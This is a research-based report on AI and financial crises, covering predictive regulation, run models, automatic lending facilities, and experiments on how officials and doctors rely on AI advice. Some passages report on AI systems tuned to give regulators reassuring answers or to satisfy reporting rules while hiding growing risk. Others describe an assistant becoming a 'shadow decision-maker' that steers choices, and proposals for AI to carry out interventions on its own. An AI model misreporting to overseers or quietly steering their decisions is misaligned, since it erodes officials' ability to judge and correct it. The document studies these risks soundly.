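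The 2023 paper is also partly out of date, because it treats AI that can reason about other people's thoughts as hypothetical. Researchers now routinely use language models to play officials, traders and depositors, though it is still unknown how accurately the models play these roles in a crisis.

Despite their warnings, Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be crucial for advising officials, because it can run scenarios much faster than human experts. In a severe shortage of cash, it may be the only way to combine all the data and trace the connections between firms. They object to letting AI make all the decisions.

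### Combining prediction with economic theory

Christopher Clayton of Yale and Antonio Coppola of Stanford have studied what a regulator can do with a model that predicts well but can't explain why. Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, consider an economy in which investors choose their assets and some of them later have to sell early at fire-sale prices. The regulator can discourage these sales with a tax, or with a subsidy for keeping the assets. With a single asset, their formula for the best intervention comes down to this:

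intervention = (effect on price × predicted sales) / cost of intervening

An AI model can predict forced sales, but the effect on price has to come from economic theory or earlier evidence. Suppose a model predicts forced sales of 100 in one market and 200 in another, and intervening costs the same in both. If the effect on price is 0.5 in the first market and 0.1 in the second, multiplying it by sales gives 50 and 20. The regulator should intervene more strongly in the first market, although the second has twice the sales. Even a perfect forecast of sales would be of little use to a regulator that had no idea how its actions affected prices.

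Better prediction helps because the regulator can act strongly when sales are large and do nothing when they are small. Suppose sales will be either 0 or 200 with equal probability. Without a forecast, the regulator must plan for the average of 100 every time. In Clayton and Coppola's framework, the gain rises with the square of the intervention, so a perfect forecast doubles the expected gain, from 100² to the average of 0² and 200², without changing the average size of the intervention.

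Investors who expect the regulator to step in will choose different assets beforehand. A future tax on selling an asset makes it less attractive to hold, but also supports its price in a crisis. That reduces the loss from a forced sale and encourages investors to buy more. This is a form of moral hazard, and it can be especially strong when the regulator can't control everyone who holds the asset.

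Subsidies, which resemble real rescues more closely, add to the moral hazard because investors expect to receive them. Clayton and Coppola found that a purely predictive model does not make this extra effect worse, because it changes when the subsidies arrive but not their expected size. A model that also shows the regulator how well its interventions work can change the expected size, so it may add to moral hazard. This result depends on their theory's assumptions, including that sales and the effects of policy are independent.

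Investors might also avoid the assets that the model monitors. *AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) reports Coppola's warning that they could move risk to a part of the financial system that regulators can't see as well.

To test whether such predictions are possible, Clayton and Coppola trained a model on the network of investors and the assets they hold. The quarterly training data ran from 2005 to the third quarter of 2019, so it contained no information about Covid. The correlation between predicted and actual trades was just under 0.30, and the model's accuracy remained good during the Covid crash. This is evidence against the broadest version of wrong-way risk, since at least one kind of prediction remained accurate under stress.

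A correlation of 0.30 still explains only about 9% of the variation in trades. The test also measured whether an investor bought or sold more of an asset than other investors did in the same quarter. It left out the buying or selling they had in common, which matters most when everyone is selling at once.

The newer version, *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026), covers non-bank investors with nearly $40 trillion in wealth. During periods of stress, its model explained differences in returns between assets more than ten times as well as traditional approaches did, though those approaches may explain very little. Clayton and Coppola also conclude that the model's predictions can benefit society even when investors respond to the policy, as Lucas warned they would.

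Coppola told Gilson that the approach "needs a lot more R&D". For a bank run it would need different data, because the model was trained on quarterly securities holdings, while depositors can leave within hours. Officials with a good forecast of withdrawals would still have to estimate how much a guarantee would reduce them, and that effect remains uncertain even for March 2023.

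## Should some responses be automatic when markets outrun officials?

A good forecast of withdrawals helps only if officials can act before the money has gone. They had about 75 hours in March 2023, and Danielsson expects them to have much less in future crises. In slides from August 2026, he estimates, using rough categories rather than measurements, that AI systems react to news within seconds and funding drains away within minutes or hours, while the official response takes days or weeks. An AI assistant can help draft a memo faster, but people still need hours to read it and agree on it.

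Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to decide some responses in advance and let them start automatically. Their case rests mainly on economic theory. Simulations support parts of it and complicate others, and no known crisis has involved a run led by AI systems.

### To run or to stay

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model the choice each bank or investor faces after a shock, which is whether to run or stay. Those that run sell assets, call in loans and withdraw funding, while those that stay leave their money where it is or even buy what others sell. The table shows the payoffs from the paper's draft, Danielsson (2024), with invented numbers added.

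| Choice | No crisis follows | A crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | b − c (10 − 8 = 2) | −c (−8) |

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the benefit if the system holds, and p is the probability that no crisis follows. Staying pays p × b − c on average, so it is better than running when p is greater than c / b. With these numbers the threshold is 80%, so a lender who sees a 25% chance of a crisis will run, even though a crisis is unlikely.

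That probability depends on what the other lenders do, because a crisis follows if enough of them run. Each lender who runs therefore gives the others more reason to run, which economists call strategic complementarity. If every lender expects the rest to stay, staying pays 2 and they all stay. If every lender expects the rest to run, staying costs 8 and they all run.

People have the same incentive to act first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion, according to Danielsson. He adds that the treasury departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users of AI in banking, so AI may soon decide when to act, or at least recommend it.

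In the model, the outcome also depends on how many lenders use AI and how slowly the others react. In one example, a bank fails if it loses 40% of its funding before central bank money arrives, six hours after a shock. All its lenders decide to run. If they are all people who withdraw steadily over 48 hours, only 12.5% of the funding is gone after six hours. If half of them use AI systems that withdraw at once, 56% is gone and the bank has failed. The bank fails once the AI share reaches about 31%.

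In the half-and-half case, cutting the official response from six hours to one would hardly help, since 51% would still be gone. Faster memos can't save this invented bank. Only money that is ready before the shock, or a promise of money that the lenders believe, could save it.

Lenders are more likely to act alike when they rely on the same data. Suppose a bank has 100 equal lenders, each with a 20% chance of misreading a harmless shock as the start of a crisis. If they judge independently, about 20 run and the bank survives. If they all use the same data and read it the same way, there is an 80% chance that none run and a 20% chance that all 100 do. The average number who run is 20 in both cases.

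Markets may therefore look calmer with AI than without it until a large shock arrives. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn that central banks might conclude from this calm that AI makes the system safer.

### AI investors in a simulated fund

*Ex Machina*, a 2026 ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested a similar choice by putting AI agents in place of a mutual fund's investors. Each agent could redeem its shares early or wait for the fund's project to finish. Theory predicted that everyone would redeem if the fund was very weak, that everyone would stay if it was very strong, and that either outcome was possible in between. The paper compared two kinds of agent.

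The first kind used Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. When the fund could default, these agents all redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough that staying would have been better for them. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". If redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, staying is better on average, at 1.35. But after an early default, an agent lowers its estimate of the value of staying and starts to redeem, so it rarely gets the good outcomes that would correct the estimate.

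The second kind, LLM agents, did not overreact to the risk of default, but they were unpredictable in the middle range. There, identical copies with identical instructions formed different expectations about one another, so some redeemed and some stayed. When each agent received slightly different private information about the fund, their expectations converged, and most switched from staying to redeeming at about the point the theory predicted.

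The LLM agents disagreed more when they all saw the same facts, which complicates Danielsson and Uthemann's warning that similar information will make AI systems act alike. The Q-learning agents fit the warning better. The experiment compared AI with economic theory and included no people, so it can't show whether human investors would have run more or less. It does suggest that a central bank needs to know what kind of AI investors are using before it can predict a run.

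### What officials would settle beforehand

The first proposal is for authorities to have their own AI systems. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest training them by federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own computers and shares only the weights, the numbers the model has learned. The shared model could then reflect what several agencies know without any of them handing over bank records. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* recommends that authorities outsource critical AI functions to vendors. Outsourcing would expose them to the kind of outage described earlier, which matters more once a response depends on the system.

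The second is a direct link between an authority's system and those of private firms. The authority could use each bank's system to simulate how it would trade if bond prices fell by 5%, and add up the results. If five systems would each sell $10 billion, no single bank would look dangerous, but the combined $50 billion of sales might push prices down by another 3%. The authority would then run the simulation again with a fall of 8%, and repeat this until the results stopped changing or the simulated market collapsed. It could also test whether an offer of central bank loans would stop the selling. The banks would not have to share their underlying data.

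A bank could tune its system to give reassuring answers, much as Danielsson expects firms to use AI to satisfy reporting rules while their risks grow. Even without such tuning, the system's answers may vary between runs, as the LLM agents' choices did. And if a central bank suddenly asks about emergency loans on a Friday afternoon, banks will suspect that it is worried. It should ask such questions every week, so that banks don't take any one of them as a sign of worry.

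The third proposal is a facility that opens automatically. In its simpler form, banks, and possibly large non-bank firms, would get access to central bank cash or securities once market indicators passed a set level. Officials would decide in advance which collateral to accept and what haircut to apply. A haircut is the gap between what collateral is worth and what the central bank lends against it, so a 10% haircut means a loan of $90 against a $100 bond.

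In the more ambitious form, the authority's AI system would use the links to test several interventions during the crisis and carry out the best one, either on its own or under the supervision of a person who could stop it.

The table shows what each proposal would fix in advance and what it would leave open. This division is an inference from Danielsson and Uthemann's descriptions, not one they make themselves.

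| Proposal | Settled beforehand | Left for officials in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's own AI system | Data, model, vendor, who runs it | Which action to take |
| Links to firms' systems | Firms' duty to answer, secrecy rules, standard questions | Whether to believe the answers and what to do about them |
| Facility with a fixed trigger | Trigger, borrowers, collateral, haircuts, price, maximum size | Whether to extend or close it, and how to treat insolvent firms |
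| Intervention chosen by AI | Objective, permitted actions, limits | Whether to stop it |

The last row conflicts with the researchers' own argument that AI is least reliable in a crisis and that nobody can fully specify the objective in advance. They reply that waiting for a person may be worse, because private AI systems are more likely to withdraw funds when timely help looks unlikely. That is a reason to have help ready, but an AI system doesn't have to choose it. A fixed trigger for short-term loans against good collateral would give lenders the same reassurance, and officials could read the rule before it took effect.

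### Objections to an automatic facility

Central banks usually prefer to keep firms guessing about whether they will step in, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. A firm that can't count on a loan has more reason to hold its own cash. A central bank that publishes a trigger gives up this advantage and may add to moral hazard.

Danielsson replies that a good trigger can keep moral hazard low. If private systems can predict that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing from strategies that pay off only after a larger fall. *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), a column by the two researchers republished on Naked Capitalism, adds that this could prevent some runs.

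With the payoffs above, if lenders see a 70% chance that no crisis follows, staying pays −1 on average, so they run. If the facility raises that chance to 90%, staying pays 1 and they stay, perhaps without anyone borrowing from it. The reply is weaker on what firms do in the years before a crisis. They may buy large amounts of the bonds the facility accepts, and a haircut limits the central bank's losses on those bonds but doesn't remove the incentive to hold them.

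Firms might also deliberately push prices down to the trigger. Suppose the facility opens after a 5% fall and prices are down 4.5%. A firm that needs cash could lose $20 million by selling enough to cause the last half point, then gain $50 million from cheap central bank funding. Danielsson accepts that a poorly designed facility would encourage this. To deter it, the authority could charge more for its loans, require several indicators to move together, or use an average over several hours, which is harder to manipulate but loses some of the time the trigger was meant to save.

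A known threshold can change how investors behave. Chinese regulators introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on 4 and 7 January 2016, and they suspended it on the night of the 7th. The regulator said investors had rushed to sell as the threshold came closer. A lending facility gives investors less reason to rush, because it offers them cash instead of taking away their chance to sell. But the authority would need to test this before relying on it.

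False alarms are unavoidable because early signals of a crisis are noisy. A low threshold triggers the response too often, and a high one may trigger it too late. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the response is. If an overnight loan facility opens needlessly, banks may ignore it or repay the next day, although its opening could frighten depositors. If a guarantee of all deposits starts needlessly, officials can't withdraw it without causing the run they feared. Automation therefore suits small, reversible loans much better than guarantees or buying bank shares.

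Frequent rescues can also make later crises harder to contain. Danielsson (2026), in *The global financial system in 2026*, compares them to the old American policy of putting out every forest fire, which let undergrowth build up for a bigger one. He thinks the response to SVB suggests that authorities now fight every crisis, and that each intervention leaves less money and credibility for the next. An automatic lending facility would therefore need a limit on its total lending. But lenders who think the limit is too low may rush to withdraw their money before the facility reaches it.

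Legal authority may be the hardest obstacle in the United States. An automatic loan to a solvent bank against good collateral would resemble ordinary discount window lending, but lending to hedge funds or pension funds would probably need the Federal Reserve's emergency powers. Using those powers requires the Board to find by vote that circumstances are "unusual and exigent". A program can't cast those votes, and Board members may be unable to make the finding in advance. Congress could instead write a trigger into law. Danielsson argues that delegating power to unelected agencies works only with narrow remits and clear accountability. That argument also favours a short list of permitted loans over an AI system with a broad objective.

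### Simpler ways to gain time

A bank can place collateral with the central bank before a crisis, so that staff have already valued it and agreed the haircut, and only the decision to lend remains. SVB had trouble doing this on its last night, which shows the benefit of preparing early. But a run as large as SVB's is hard to cover in full. At a 10% haircut, covering the $142 billion that customers withdrew or asked for would have taken about $158 billion of collateral, or three quarters of the bank's assets. Smaller runs would need much less, and even partial cover might give officials another day.

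Standing facilities are always open, so they have no trigger that anyone could manipulate. Since 2021, the Federal Reserve has had a standing repo facility, which lends cash overnight against Treasury and agency securities. Officials set the terms in advance, and borrowers decide when to use it. A bank may avoid borrowing because of stigma, the fear that others will take the loan as a sign of distress. Many firms are also not eligible.

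Trading halts give officials more time to respond by slowing the market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the experiment with fund investors, mentions such circuit breakers as a possible tool. Fair Observer's *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026) calls for more "friction" in markets generally, so that they move at the speed of institutions.

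A pause in share trading does not stop depositors from moving their money. Danielsson also doubts that authorities could simply switch off private AI systems. Banks may depend on them to function, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than it prevents.

Playbooks agreed in advance need no new powers. A playbook lists who calls whom, which figures each agency supplies and which legal texts are ready to complete. The FDIC could have written much of the general reasoning in its case for the systemic risk exception before the SVB weekend, leaving blanks for the bank's name, the figures and the evidence of contagion. An AI assistant could keep such drafts up to date and fill in the blanks, and a bad draft would do no harm until someone signed it. This is the cheapest of these measures, though nobody has measured how many hours it would save.

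### What central banks have done

Central bankers are discussing the problem more than automating their response. Koranyi and Canepa, reporting for Reuters from the ECB's annual conference in July 2026, found broad agreement that AI could disrupt everything from bank lending to security and create problems that officials cannot yet imagine. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at the European Systemic Risk Board, recommend competition policy, consumer protection, and changes to banking rules and supervision. These measures would work slowly, making the system less fragile before a shock.

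No known central bank facility opens on a market trigger without a human decision. The Bank of England has built something between an automatic facility and an improvised one, in response to the 2022 pension fund crisis rather than to AI. In January 2025 it began taking applications for a facility that lends to pension funds, insurers and related investment funds against British government bonds. Firms sign up and agree the terms in advance, which leaves much less to do during a crisis. The Bank still decides when the bond market is disorderly enough to open the facility.

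## When do officials rely too much or too little on AI advice?

As long as officials decide when to open an emergency facility or guarantee deposits, the value of AI advice depends partly on whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how people use AI advice, mostly with doctors, students and paid online volunteers. A few tested police officers, civil servants or central bank staff, but no known experiment has tested officials in a financial crisis.

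### Too much, too little, or only when it suits

Overreliance means following wrong AI advice when the person could have known it was wrong. For example, an official might accept an assistant's statement that a bank's deposits have stabilised, although a table on the next page of the same memo shows withdrawals rising. The official would make the opposite mistake, underreliance, if the assistant correctly reported that withdrawals were rising and the official dismissed this because the bank's chief executive sounded calm on the phone.

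Automation bias is the tendency to give information more weight because it comes from a machine. An official shows this bias when they accept a claim from an AI assistant that they would have questioned from a junior analyst. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow machine advice mainly when it agrees with what the person already believes. An official who favours a guarantee may scrutinise a memo that recommends one less closely than a memo that doesn't.

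A warning that the assistant makes mistakes may reduce automation bias, but it also gives another excuse to officials who already ignore advice they don't like.

### When checking the advice pays off

Suppose a question has one correct answer, such as whether a bank's deposits fell on Friday. Three numbers determine how often the official and the assistant get it right together:

joint accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

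Here a is the assistant's accuracy, c is the share of its correct advice that the official overrides, and w is the share of its wrong advice that the official corrects. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | a | c | w | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful official | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Hurried official | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Distrustful official | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
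| Careful official, weaker assistant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Hurried official, weaker assistant | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

When the assistant is right 80% of the time, the careful official does no better than the assistant alone. They correct 40% of its mistakes but wrongly override 10% of its correct advice, and it gives correct advice four times as often as wrong advice. An official improves on this assistant only if the share of its mistakes they correct (w) is more than four times the share of its correct advice they override (c). If the assistant is right 95% of the time, w must be more than 19 times c.

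A good assistant is therefore hard to improve on, and an official who checks its advice for months may see little benefit. But if the assistant's accuracy falls to 50% in a crisis, the same careful checking raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. An official who stopped checking in calm times because it seemed pointless would lose that benefit when it was largest.

The formula also covers complete selective adherence, where an official follows the assistant only when it agrees with them. Suppose there are two options and the official's first instinct is right 60% of the time. Their final choice is always their first instinct, so they are still right 60% of the time however good the assistant is, and the advice can only make them more confident.

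All of this assumes that every mistake is equally serious, and no one can look up afterwards whether a rescue was the right decision. So the formula fits the factual claims in an options memo much better than the recommendation at the end.

### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

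People with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as officials do at the end of a crisis weekend. When people created something open-ended, such as a text, there was an estimated gain of 0.19. That gain was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. This supports using an assistant to draft the memo more than using it to choose the option.

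The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the underlying experiments shows both cases, using an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%. According to the formula, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

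If experienced officials judge rescues better than AI does, as Danielsson and Uthemann believe, these results suggest that AI advice would help them. But nobody has measured which is better at this task, and each may be better at a different part of it. The results also varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems were older and simpler than today's assistants.

### Experiments with officials

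The best test of automation bias among civil servants found none. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Only the third used civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert.

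The second experiment did find selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert. If so, a well-known failure can change how officials use advice, at least for a while.

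*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This protects against some bad advice, but it also prevents good advice from correcting a mistaken intuition. In March 2023, an official who was sure that SVB's troubles would stay in California might have rejected a correct warning about other banks for the same reason.

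The closest evidence on financial officials comes from an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested staff on document questions and data analysis. Staff using generative AI answered the document questions 34% faster than a comparison group, and the quality of their answers was 17% higher. On data analysis, the quality of their work was 12% lower and they saved no significant amount of time. The experiment scored finished work, so it can't show whether staff accepted bad analysis or had trouble using the tool. Even so, the same staff may need much closer checks when they use AI for data analysis than when they use it to answer questions about documents.

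### Doctors with a language model

Most of the newest evidence on experts who use language models comes from medicine. Like crisis officials, doctors make serious decisions with incomplete information, but doctors see many similar cases and usually learn how these turned out.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

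The group with correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so making the advice optional did not prevent the harm. Training did not prevent it either, and the study had no untrained group to show whether training reduced it.

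In this trial, "automation bias" means any uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice. The trial did not test whether the physicians would have accepted the same errors from a colleague.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating only 19.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5%. In the formula, w is therefore roughly 0.2 for inexperienced radiologists and just under 0.5 for very experienced ones. This small laboratory experiment also illustrates the danger that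 officials will learn to trust an assistant on easy tasks and keep trusting it on harder ones.

Underreliance is common too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model and limited the rest to conventional sources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those who had it missed much of its potential benefit. They may have ignored good answers or asked worse questions than the researchers did.

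AI advice may also do less harm outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations. Researchers could do little better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted, so there was no sign that the physicians had simply copied its assessments. However, the physicians also saw the patients themselves, whereas an official who reads an assistant's summary of 40 bank reports often has no other information about those banks.

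It is still uncertain whether language models make overreliance worse than older software did. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons to expect that they do. The models' fluent explanations make advice seem credible, and they write about every subject in the same voice, so readers can't tell from the tone where a model's knowledge runs out. An experienced Treasury lawyer, by contrast, will usually sound less sure when discussing bond pricing. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the studies it found had not tested this argument directly.

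### What a deadline changes

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 American adults online to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The rules were on the screen, so participants needed logic but no medical knowledge. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its advice at once, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer.

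Half of the participants worked with timers that prompted them to finish each puzzle within a minute. In the table, overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed. A second-best answer earned half a point towards accuracy.

| | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Seconds per puzzle without timers | Seconds per puzzle with timers |
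|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first follow much more of the bad advice, but their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without any advice. Hurried people who saw the advice first still did better than the AI alone, which scored 70%, and far better than hurried people without advice. Taking the assistant away from tired officials could therefore do more harm than their overreliance, as long as the assistant is still about as accurate as usual.

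An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people who alternated between timed and untimed periods, did not find a significant rise in overreliance under time pressure. One reason may be that people kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. Officials may likewise keep skimming memos after the most urgent day of a crisis, even when they have time to read them. This is speculation, since the puzzles in the experiment took about a minute each and did not affect anyone's savings.

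Deadlines can also make officials rely too little on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a case themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their judgement usually made them rely on the AI less. Similarly, an official who has already decided on a guarantee may give too little weight to a sound objection from an AI that arrives 20 minutes before the announcement.

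### How advice becomes the decision

An institution can come to depend on an assistant even if each official uses it sensibly. This dependence often starts when staff use unapproved tools. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 2026), which draws on 31 interviews in eight administrations, reports that civil servants often used commercial tools outside official channels for jobs such as summarising reports or drafting emails. The OECD, which reviewed official guidelines in 14 countries, also finds that public servants are adopting generative AI "often without formal oversight".

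Danielsson and Uthemann expect the same in financial authorities, even where the rules exclude AI from important decisions. Staff will use the best methods they know from universities and banks, and an authority that stops them will get worse analysis. As trust in the system grows and it takes over all the monitoring, managers may have no other analysis to compare it with.

A formal right to refuse an AI assistant's advice may mean little if the assistant also chooses what officials discuss. Suppose an assistant monitors 40 banks during a run and lists three for the Sunday meeting. Officials can reject its advice on those three, but they never discuss the other 37. If the assistant has missed the bank that fails on Monday, they have in effect decided not to help it. Danielsson (2024), in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, calls such a system a "shadow decision-maker" because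 it presents advice in a way that is hard to reject. The wording and order of the options in a memo add to this influence and make it harder to determine who is legally responsible.

Human advisers have the same power. In March 2023, Treasury staff decided which banks to call and what to put before the Secretary. But she could ask several of them how they had reached their conclusions, and they might have disagreed. If they had all used the same AI assistant, she would have had fewer independent opinions than it seemed.

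The interviews show that civil servants use AI informally, and the Joint Research Centre discusses both dependency and empowerment. But no known study has followed a financial authority long enough to show that its other methods fell out of use or that an AI assistant came to steer its decisions.

An authority can limit the risk by continuing to do some of the work without AI. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) recommends that policymakers keep the ability to do so and choose the model, data and infrastructure themselves. If an assistant extracts 200 figures a week, staff could find 20 by hand before looking at its answers. This would take 80 minutes a week if each figure took four minutes, the time the Federal Reserve's analysts needed per question. Staff would stay in practice and would notice if the assistant's error rate rose.

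### Judging before seeing the advice

In the alien experiment, answering first lowered overreliance under time pressure from 59% to 44%. It also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more time, and raised accuracy by only two points, which may be due to chance. Requiring everyone to answer first would therefore add little accuracy for the extra time.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may help some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. Among these participants, answering first raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This analysis was exploratory. Personality tests did not reliably predict who would rely too much, so an authority would have to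 observe its officials in rehearsals to find out.

Before opening the memo, each official could write down the option they favour and the fact that would change their mind. This might take five minutes, which officials could spare even in a crisis. But experts who have worked out their own answer may pay less attention to the advice that follows. Writing down what would change their mind might counter this, but nobody seems to have tested it with officials.

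### Making people engage with the advice

Software can also put a small obstacle between the advice and the decision, such as hiding a recommendation until the user asks for it or requiring a reason before the user accepts it. Earlier research found that such obstacles can reduce overreliance, and that people who enjoy thinking hard benefit most. Having to ask for the advice is the weakest of these obstacles, and it may not be enough. Physicians in the Pakistan trial had to choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations, but this did not make them check what they read.

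People are also more likely to defer to AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. So it may be better to make checking easier than to make acceptance harder. If the memo links each figure to its source, an official working at the speed of the Federal Reserve's analysts could check the three most important ones in about four minutes, though this wouldn't catch a wrong forecast.

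### Showing how reliable the advice is

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit, on average, from displaying an AI's confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a better result from a newer trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

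The scores came from three language models of different families rather than from ChatGPT's own confidence. This may explain the better result, because a model that has made a mistake is often confident about it. But the researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may find a planted error easier to spot than one they would also have made. If all the models had learned the same false lesson from the last crisis, the light would be green for advice based on that lesson.

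An official can check a coloured mark in seconds, but to produce it, staff need three additional models and a safe place to run them on confidential data. Danielsson also wants AI recommendations to come with a measure of their statistical accuracy, and says authorities will have to overcome their own reluctance to publish such figures. A reliability score for the claim that withdrawals reached $42 billion can be based on thousands of similar checks. There is no such record for the claim that a guarantee will stop the run, so a green mark would be misleading.

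### Explanations and a division of labour

Explanations of the AI's advice have a poor record as a remedy. They made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, and had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that they can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. An official who spends several minutes reading a page of fluent reasons may end up more convinced of a mistake.

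The format of an AI system's explanation may affect how useful it is. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several ways of presenting a model's reasoning to physicians, which most earlier studies had not done. An explanation is most likely to help when the reader can check it. For example, an official can check "Deposits fell by 12%, see page 3 of the bank's report" much more easily than "conditions resemble 2008".

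Vaccaro and colleagues think dividing the work may be better than having a person and an AI each make the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss. In a bank rescue, the assistant could collect and compare figures, which staff would still have to check, while officials decide how much moral hazard to accept. Staff could agree on this division months before a crisis.

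## How does the framing of options change what officials choose?

Even if an assistant only collects figures and officials make every value judgement, the way it describes the options can change which one they pick. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Researchers have measured it in members of parliament and civil servants, and other experiments show that AI-written text changes readers' views. None of these experiments involved a bank rescue, so any lessons for a rescue memo have to be inferred from other decisions.

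### Saving $200 billion or losing $400 billion

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that the framing of options can change what people choose. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Only 28% chose the gamble. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and 78% of them chose the gamble.

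Officials could face a similar choice over a group of failing banks with $600 billion of deposits.

| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Save $200 billion | One-third chance of saving all $600 billion, two-thirds chance of saving nothing |
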